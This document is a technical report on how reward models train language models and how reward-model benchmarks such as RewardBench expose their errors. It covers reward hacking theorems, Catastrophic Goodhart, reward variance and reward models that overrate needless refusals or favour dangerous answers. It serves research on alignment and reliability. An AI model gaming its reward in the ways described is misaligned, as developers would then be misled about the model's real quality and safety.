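# Why reward-model benchmarks matter for the safety and reliability of aligned language models

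## How reward models train language models and how they are tested

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. People can judge an answer far more easily than they can write rules for a good one, but no team could read every answer a language model writes during training. The reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements and then scores the remaining answers.

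The language model being trained is called the policy. Training changes the policy so that its answers score higher, regardless of which qualities raise the score. If a reward model gives high scores to flattery or confident guesses, the policy can learn to produce both. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks for reward models, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. Developers can use them to check a reward model's scores before training a policy with it.

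### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Reward models became part of language-model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy to raise the score it gets from a reward model learned from human comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still describes essentially the same method.

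The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model could follow instructions passably and was the starting point for the later stages.

Contractors then ranked responses to a further 33,000 prompts, comparing four to nine responses to the same prompt at a time. The fine-tuned model wrote most of these responses. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt with one marked as better. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 such pairs, so ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs.

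To build the reward model, the team took a language model, removed the final layer that chooses the next word, and had it output a single number instead. Training that number requires some link between scores and human choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

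Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

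Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the reward model's parameters, $D$ the collection of preference pairs, $y^+$ the response the rater chose, $y^-$ the one the rater rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the collection. If the model gives two responses scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose the first and 1.31 when the rater chose the second. In the second case, training pushes the scores toward the opposite order.

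This loss reflects truth and harm only through the raters' choices. If raters favour a confident wrong answer, the reward model lowers its loss by scoring that answer higher. InstructGPT's training data had a known gap of this kind because Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training judgements. They cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but told contractors to put those qualities first only in the final evaluation.

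In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to raise the following quantity:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of responses $y$ that the policy $\pi$ writes to training prompts $x$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures this movement as the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if a response scores 2.0 and the policy has become 100 times as likely to write it as the reference model was, then with $\beta = 0.1$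 the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46, which leaves 1.54.

Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality developers want falls. Most of their comparisons involved responses from the fine-tuned model, so the reward model's training data included little text like what a very different policy might write, and its scores for such text were unreliable.

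The procedure worked well enough to spread. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information from the input, the rate of invented information was 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of this improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, which plain GPT-3 had not received. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, production teams now rarely run the pipeline just once and keep updating the preference data, the safety policies and the reward model.

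### What developers do with the scores

InstructGPT's last stage used PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO samples new responses from the policy and compares each response's score with the score another network predicts. Responses that score above the prediction become more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which became widely used with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, doesn't need the extra network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If three responses score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, the first becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the middle one stays about as likely as before. Both algorithms are on-policy, meaning they learn from responses the current policy writes.

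DPO (direct preference optimization) drops the separate reward model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) sets out the trick: the policy that maximizes $J$ has a known mathematical form, and from that form one can read a reward back out of the policy,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two responses to it. A developer can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy straight from preference pairs. But somebody or something has to say which response in each pair is better, and a reward model often does that job, by scoring two responses and labelling the higher one as chosen. Its errors then reach the policy as wrong labels.

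Reward models have two other uses that involve no reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the language model. In data filtering, the developer keeps the top-scoring responses and fine-tunes the language model on them. Lambert suggests generating 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt for data filtering. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists filtering and selection at the time of use alongside RLHF as established uses of reward models.

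The same flaw does different amounts of damage in these settings. Suppose the reward model overrates a kind of bad response that the policy writes once in a thousand tries. In best-of-16 sampling, about 1.6% of the sets of 16 responses will include one. If such responses come up during PPO or GRPO training, each one makes the policy slightly more likely to write others like it, and after enough updates they may become its usual answer.

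### Judges, rubrics and automatic tests

Some tasks can be scored without a learned judge, by running a program's tests or comparing a maths answer with the known solution. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the simplest scheme for code, which gives a reward of 1 if all tests pass and 0 if any fails, usually without a reward model. Training with rewards like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

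Open-ended answers are harder. One approach breaks quality into a rubric, a list of criteria that a response meets or misses. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which applies rubrics to feedback on essays, defines the reward as the weighted share of criteria met:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_k c_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

Each of the $k$ criteria has a weight $w_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, a response that meets the first two criteria earns (3 + 1)/5, or 0.8. An LLM judge, a language model that assesses responses in words or verdicts, usually decides whether a response meets each criterion. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, the reward then depends heavily on how good that judge is.

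LLM judges can also compare whole responses. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on one of the chipmaker NVIDIA's language models, reads the conversation and two candidate responses, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. Researchers call such a judge a generative reward model when it supplies rewards for training. It can also be trained on human preference data, as NVIDIA did for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), using GRPO on human comparisons. NVIDIA had concluded from earlier research that generative reward models work better than Bradley-Terry models on unfamiliar material and are harder to exploit.

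Learned reward models are mostly not used for tasks with checkable answers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a typical split. It uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a generative reward model for tasks without a checkable answer, where the model estimates the chance that a response beats a fixed reference. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, reward models that output only a score, and generative reward models in its general training. Rules are precise but cover few tasks. Reward models that output only a score are efficient and consistent but easier for the policy to exploit. Generative reward models are harder to exploit but give noisier scores.

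Scalar reward models have become less dominant but are still in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers gave up conventional scalar reward models for rubrics and a generative reward model, with the policy itself acting as the judge. Yet *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe published three months later, ends with on-policy training on 75,815 prompts against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model that anyone can download. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes an "alignment teacher", a model built for conversation and agreement with human preferences. It is trained mainly through RLHF, with a generative reward model that averages scores over rubrics. Training for these openly released models still relies on learned judgement for helpfulness, tone and much else that no automatic test can settle, though closed laboratories may work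 differently.

### Accuracy, and how far people agree

Benchmarks for reward models mostly report accuracy, which is the share of test items on which the reward model scores the better response higher. Four invented pairs show the calculation.

| Prompt | Score of the better response | Score of the worse response | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic question | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Request for a summary | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes |
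| Request for help with a crime | −1.0 | −3.5 | Yes |
| Medical question | 0.5 | 4.0 | No |

The reward model puts three of the four pairs in the right order, so its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The summary pair, whose scores are nearly equal, counts as much as the crime pair, and the medical error counts only once although its gap is the widest in the table. That error would affect a policy in training the most, because the bad medical answer has the highest score of all eight responses. Accuracy also ignores reward variance, the spread of scores over the responses that a particular policy is likely to write.

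When human preferences determine which response is better, people do not always agree. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group agreed on 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues also cite earlier work on summaries in which researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Ouyang's team split its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the contractors in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy.

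The highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting a single rater's choices depends on how disagreement among raters is spread across pairs. If some pairs are obvious to everybody and the rest split raters evenly, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that no reward model can score above 72.6%. If instead every pair divides raters roughly 84 to 16, two raters will still agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a reward model that always sided with the majority would score 84%. A result of 72.4% could therefore be nearly perfect or more than ten points below the best possible score. Even a perfect result wouldn't settle much about safety, because it would only mean that the reward model predicted the raters' preferences correctly, including the mistaken ones.

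### The original RewardBench

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) created *RewardBench* partly to fix this problem. The researchers, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, released it in March 2024 and described it as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. They saw that developers documented and evaluated their pretrained models and finished policies at length but paid far less attention to the reward models used in between. Developers who did test reward models used validation data left over from earlier RLHF projects, where disagreement among raters limited accuracy to between 60 and 70%. Several popular newer preference datasets had no test set.

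RewardBench replaced bare preference with pairs in which one response is better for a reason that a person can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Its 2,985 pairs fall into four sets:

- **Chat** (358 pairs) sets good answers to everyday requests against clearly weaker ones.
- **Chat Hard** (456 pairs) contains trick questions and near misses, many of them polished responses to a slightly different prompt.
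- **Safety** (740 pairs) covers refusals, both warranted and unwarranted.
- **Reasoning** (1,431 pairs) sets correct code against code with a bug, in six programming languages, and correct mathematical solutions against faulty ones.

The overall score also included results on the older preference test sets, at half weight.

Over 80 reward models were tested, and Chat Hard separated them well. Starling-RM-34B, which ranked fifth among the open models with an overall score of 81.4, scored 96.9% on Chat but only 31.3% on the Chat Hard items built from neighbouring prompts. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model's errors were systematic, and its scores on those items followed something other than whether the response answered the question.

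The Safety set is the most relevant to this report. It tests whether a reward model prefers refusals only when they are appropriate. In 490 of its pairs, the request is harmful or otherwise one that a model should decline, and the better response is a refusal. A reward model that scored every refusal higher would get all of these right, two thirds of the set, but it would fail on the other 250 pairs, where the better response is a helpful answer. Those pairs come from XSTest, a collection of prompts that include harmless questions with alarming words in them, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

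Lambert and colleagues found three patterns. Some reward models handled both kinds of request well. Starling-RM-34B, for example, ranked the right response first on 84% of the dangerous requests and 93.6% of the harmless ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a DPO-trained model that they scored through its implicit reward, favored refusal, with 93% on dangerous requests but 41.6% on harmless ones. UltraRM-13b favored answering. It got 94.8% of the harmless requests right but only 18% of the dangerous ones, so on the other 82% it scored the dangerous answer at least as high as the refusal. Its respectable results on Chat-style items in the same benchmark don't show this.

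RewardBench did not test whether a policy trained on UltraRM-13b would give dangerous answers. It called studying the link between benchmark scores and usefulness in RLHF the crucial next step, and Malik and colleagues took this up in the harder RewardBench 2.

The case for using these benchmarks as a safety measure depends on two claims. The first is that errors in the reward noticeably affect the trained model, despite the KL penalty and everything else the policy learns from. The second is that a fixed set of test items can reveal those errors before training starts. Every benchmark could miss harmful errors if, for instance, the worst ones occur on responses that only a policy already trained against the reward would write.

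## Mathematical results on reward errors

A reward model can rank nearly every pair of answers correctly and still cause serious problems if its few mistakes are among the answers it scores highest. An example with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt are spread evenly in true quality between 0 and 1, except that one answer in 1,000 contains a made-up source and is worth 0. The reward model scores answers with a made-up source just above 1, higher than any other answer, and scores the rest at their true quality. It misranks two randomly chosen answers only if exactly one has a made-up source, which happens 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 of the time, or 0.2%, so its accuracy is about 99.8%. On a test set of 2,985 such pairs, the size of RewardBench, it would make about six errors.

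Best-of-n sampling returns a flawed answer whenever at least one of the n answers has the flaw, which has probability $1 - 0.999^n$. Otherwise, it returns the best of n unflawed answers, which has an average quality of $n/(n+1)$.

| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that the winner is flawed | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
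| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Choosing from more answers helps up to 31 answers and then hurts. At 1,000 answers, users would be better off with an answer picked at random. The single peak fits a general result. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions and with a bounded true reward, as the score is optimized harder, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. Researchers have measured similar curves in simulations.

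### Low average error, high regret

Regret is the true reward that a policy forgoes compared with the best policy available:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J^*(\pi') - J^*(\pi)$$

Here $J^*(\pi)$ is the average true reward of policy $\pi$. In the example, choosing the truly best of 1,000 answers would give an average quality of about 0.999, while choosing by score gives 0.37. The regret is therefore 0.63, even though the average error of the scores over the policy's ordinary answers is only 0.001.

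Fluri and colleagues devoted a 2024 paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, to this mismatch, and its subtitle gives the result: low training error does not guarantee low regret. Nor does low error on a test set drawn from the same source, as the example shows. A short calculation explains why. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error of the scores over responses from the starting policy. If optimization makes no response more than $C$ times as likely as it was, then the average error over the new responses is at most $C\varepsilon$, and

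$$\mathrm{Reg} \le 2C\varepsilon,$$

where the comparison is with the best policy under the same limit. The factor of 2 is there because the scores can underrate the best policy and overrate the chosen one.

For best-of-n, $C$ equals n, since a response can't be chosen more often than it is sampled. With 16 answers, the bound in the example is 0.032, and the actual regret is about 0.015. With 1,000 answers, the bound is 2, which is twice the quality scale and so guarantees nothing. Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on $C$ and can make a response a million times more likely. A low test error is therefore reassuring only if something limits how far the policy moves from the responses in the test.

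### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked for a stronger guarantee: that raising the score can never lower the true reward, whichever route the policy takes. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

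In other words, a change of policy that looks like an improvement under one reward is a loss under the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two sets of cleaned rooms in the opposite order to the owner. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner values the attic at 1 and the other two at 2 together. Small changes in value can also matter. A reward that counts every room as 1 is safe if the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the owner then prefers a clean kitchen to the other two rooms together, while the reward ranks the two rooms higher.

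The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a region in which all the action probabilities can vary freely. If two reward functions each distinguish between at least some policies in such a set, they are hackable unless they rank all the policies in the same order. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid this problem, because the restricted set also contains an open set.

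A perfect ranking of individual responses isn't enough either. For example, three responses could have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and scores of 3, 1 and 0 (again invented numbers), which gives 100% accuracy. A policy that always writes the middle response has an average true reward of 2 and an average score of 1. A policy that writes the best and worst responses equally often averages 1.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the score but lowers the true reward. For a single prompt, such reversals are impossible only if the score equals the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

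For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that some imperfect but unhackable reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that this result needs another condition, that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each action occurs in each state, do not all lie on one line. The same work derives the theorem on open sets from a more general theory, which also covers errors in an agent's model of its environment. The correction is minor, and the finite case offers little practical reassurance anyway, because the existence of a safe reward doesn't mean that a developer has learned it from preference pairs.

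The theorems assume finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Language models with a maximum response length can fit that description, but they have far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so they can't vary every probability freely. The theorem on open sets therefore doesn't strictly apply to the policies one network can represent. Skalse and colleagues show by example that its conclusion holds for some infinite sets of policies without an open region and fails for others.

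They also consider their definition arguably too strict, because a pair of rewards counts as hackable even if the only reversal involves behaviour that training would never find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A proof of this kind shows that a harmful path exists, but experiments are needed to find out how often training follows it, since that depends on where training starts, how it moves and when it stops.

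Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to what developers worry about. They start from a reward that correlates with the true reward over the responses of a reference policy. Hacking occurs if optimizing it leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's:

$$J^*(\pi_{\text{optimized}}) < J^*(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this version and describes it as less strict than Skalse's. The three-response example passes because the highest-scoring policy always writes the best response. The example with made-up sources fails because the highest-scoring policy writes only responses with made-up sources, so the true reward falls from about 0.5 at the start to 0.

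### Large errors and the KL penalty

Developers normally stop well before that extreme, and the KL penalty is their usual means of doing so. The policy that maximizes score minus penalty has the form

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Under this formula, the size of an error matters as well as its effect on the ranking. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy in the made-up-source example writes flawed answers about 1% of the time. If the reward model scored those answers 2 instead of just over 1, the optimal policy would write them 99.5% of the time. Accuracy is 99.8% and best-of-n performs identically in both cases.

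Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what happens when errors have no upper limit. They write the score as the true reward plus an error and ask how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{st}\,P(X>t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s>0.$$

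If the scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target average score and any limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. It can do this by very occasionally producing responses with enormous scores. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses raises the average score by more than 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.013. Raising the frequency of scores above a million from once in $10^{18}$ responses to once in a million gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00003. With a light tail such as $e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 1 at either threshold.

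A policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy almost always produces ordinary responses. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average therefore stays close to the reference policy's average while the reward model's score rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

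Their result for light tails is more hopeful. If the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit. This can fail if the error depends on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward but is large for mediocre responses and absent for the rest. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and the true reward stops rising. Errors in real reward models plausibly depend on the true reward too, since a feature such as a confident tone can earn a high score and make a wrong answer worse.

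To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores, but a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in score, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out rarer and larger errors. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

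Kwa and colleagues don't predict that training will find the low-KL policies in their proof. A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but still allows other reward hacking, as the score of 2 in the example shows. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked with imperfect rewards.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a different penalty, the Rényi divergence:

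$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right], \qquad \alpha>1.$$

The Rényi penalty takes a power of the probability ratio, so it heavily penalizes making a very rare response much more common. In the $1/t^3$ example with $\alpha = 2$, the penalty rises from about 6.9 at a threshold of 1,000 to 13.8 at a million, whereas the KL penalty shrinks towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a class of tails somewhat lighter than in this example, a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the average score finite. The Rényi penalty also kept scores closer to the true reward than the KL penalty did in their experiments, which used artificially heavy-tailed rewards and token sequences chosen to attack the reward model.

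They prove a similar limit for best-of-n, where the score grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyses how responses cluster near the maximum of a bounded score and finds that rare extreme scores can still dominate selection.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

A reward model can also fail by being too faint. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how fast the true reward rises during training by policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. The key quantity is the reward variance for a given policy and prompt:

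$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. Scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 can rank three responses perfectly but provide almost no signal for updating the policy.

Razin and colleagues proved three theorems about the time $t_\gamma$ it takes for the average true reward to rise by $\gamma$. They assumed that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that training takes infinitely small steps with exact gradients.

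**Low variance makes training slow.** For language models that write one token at a time,

$$t_\gamma = \Omega\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]^{-1/3}\Big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and $\Omega$ marks a lower bound up to factors such as the maximum response length. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for the score and for the true reward, with or without a KL penalty. The gradient shrinks with the variance, and the proof shows that it can't quickly recover, because the higher derivatives shrink too. *MMR1* (2025) adds a bound from the other side for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm: the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance.

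**A perfectly accurate reward model can teach worse than an inaccurate one.** For any starting policy there are two reward models, $r$ and $r'$, with

$$\mathrm{acc}(r)=1,\quad t_\gamma \text{ arbitrarily large}; \qquad \mathrm{acc}(r')\le \frac{2}{|\mathcal{Y}|},\quad t_\gamma = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^\gamma\mid x)}\right).$$

The number of possible responses, $|\mathcal{Y}|$, is so large that the accuracy of $r'$ is practically zero. The response $y^\gamma$ is good enough to supply the desired gain. The accurate model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write, while $r'$ scores $y^\gamma$ far above the other responses and misorders nearly all of them. The policy learns quickly from $r'$ because it needs to find only one good response. A more general version of the theorem holds for almost any two accuracy values, so the result doesn't imply that accuracy is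 harmful. It shows that at nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others barely change it.

**The best reward model depends on the policy.** There are reward models $r$ and $r'$ and families of starting policies $\Pi$ and $\Pi'$, all with the same initial true reward, such that for any $T \ge 1$

$$\pi_0\in\Pi:\; t_\gamma(r)=O(1),\; t_\gamma(r')=\Omega(T); \qquad \pi_0\in\Pi':\; t_\gamma(r')=O(1),\; t_\gamma(r)=\Omega(T).$$

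Each reward model gives a high score to a different good response. A policy that already writes that response fairly often learns from the score, but if a policy almost never writes it, almost all the responses it does write get equal scores. This theorem and the one on accuracy treat the policy as a table with a separate adjustable number for every response, which is much simpler than a neural network.

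Razin and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds in real models. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and trained it with RLOO, which like GRPO compares several responses to one prompt. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts with on-policy pairs. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. They made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order, and also trained the language model on ArmoRM directly. All the scores were on a common scale.

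| Reward function | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

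After one epoch (one pass through the training prompts), reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was −0.51 for off-policy accuracy and −0.28 for on-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The squeezed reward trained the policy more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

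These correlations cover only six reward models, excluding the true reward, and the researchers built one of the six to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Among the other five, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, so comparing those five can't separate the effects of the two. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy can be misleading, but the correlation of −0.51 is not a general estimate of how accuracy relates to training success. Razin and colleagues note that the relation changes with the choice of reward models.

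A second set of experiments used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, and several Pythia and Llama policies. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B, the lowest scorer on RewardBench, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it also increased the scores it gave the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them. Multiplying all scores by a constant would raise the variance without making the responses easier to tell apart, and in preliminary tests it didn't change the trends.

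Accuracy still matters for safety. Razin and colleagues caution that more accurate reward models are usually less susceptible to reward hacking. In longer runs with the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained the policy poorly and tended to cause hacking. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. The theorems concern the early phase of training, when an accurate reward model that raises the true reward slowly may trail a less accurate one that it would later overtake.

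The variance problem does not arise in best-of-n sampling. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, because it picks the best of the n responses however small the gaps between their scores. Perfect accuracy is a strict requirement, though, and even the reward model with 99.8% accuracy did not meet it.

### Errors that do little harm, and some that help

A follow-up paper, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), sorts reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training. One of its results qualifies the example of the made-up sources. If a reward model is wrong only about responses that the starting policy rarely produces, then for a while, training on its scores yields nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. The proof covers a simplified softmax policy with one prompt, no KL penalty and exact gradients. For the guarantee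 to hold over longer training, the misjudged responses must be rarer at the start, and their maximum permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time.

An example with only two responses shows how long the delay can be. Suppose the flawed response scores 1 and the other scores 0. Policy gradient eventually raises the flawed response to half of all answers, but this takes about 76 times as long if it starts at 1 in 1,000 as it does from 1 in 10. A rare error that is harmless in a short training run can therefore do severe damage in a longer one, and the benchmark result can be the same in both cases.

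Other errors speed up training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 but is rare, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and is common, and all others have a reward of −1. A policy trained on the true reward first moves to the mediocre response and then stalls because it rarely writes the best one. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly to the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

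Rubrics that award partial credit can produce the same stall. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, giving half the reward for each could teach the policy only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

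They then adjusted the accuracy measure to fit the theory. Their harm-aware version does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse response scores below the policy's average for that prompt, because training generally won't make such a response more common. They tested it by training four small language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set.

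## Simulations with a known true reward

To measure how often the problems that the theorems describe occur in ordinary training, researchers need a true reward that they can look up for any response at any point in training. Getting this from human judgement would be expensive, so simulations treat a reward model's scores as the true reward.

Researchers treat the scores of a strong reward model, usually called the gold reward model, as the true reward. They use the gold model to label preference pairs and train weaker reward models, known as proxies, on those labels. They then optimize a policy against a proxy, using the gold model only to evaluate the policy's outputs.

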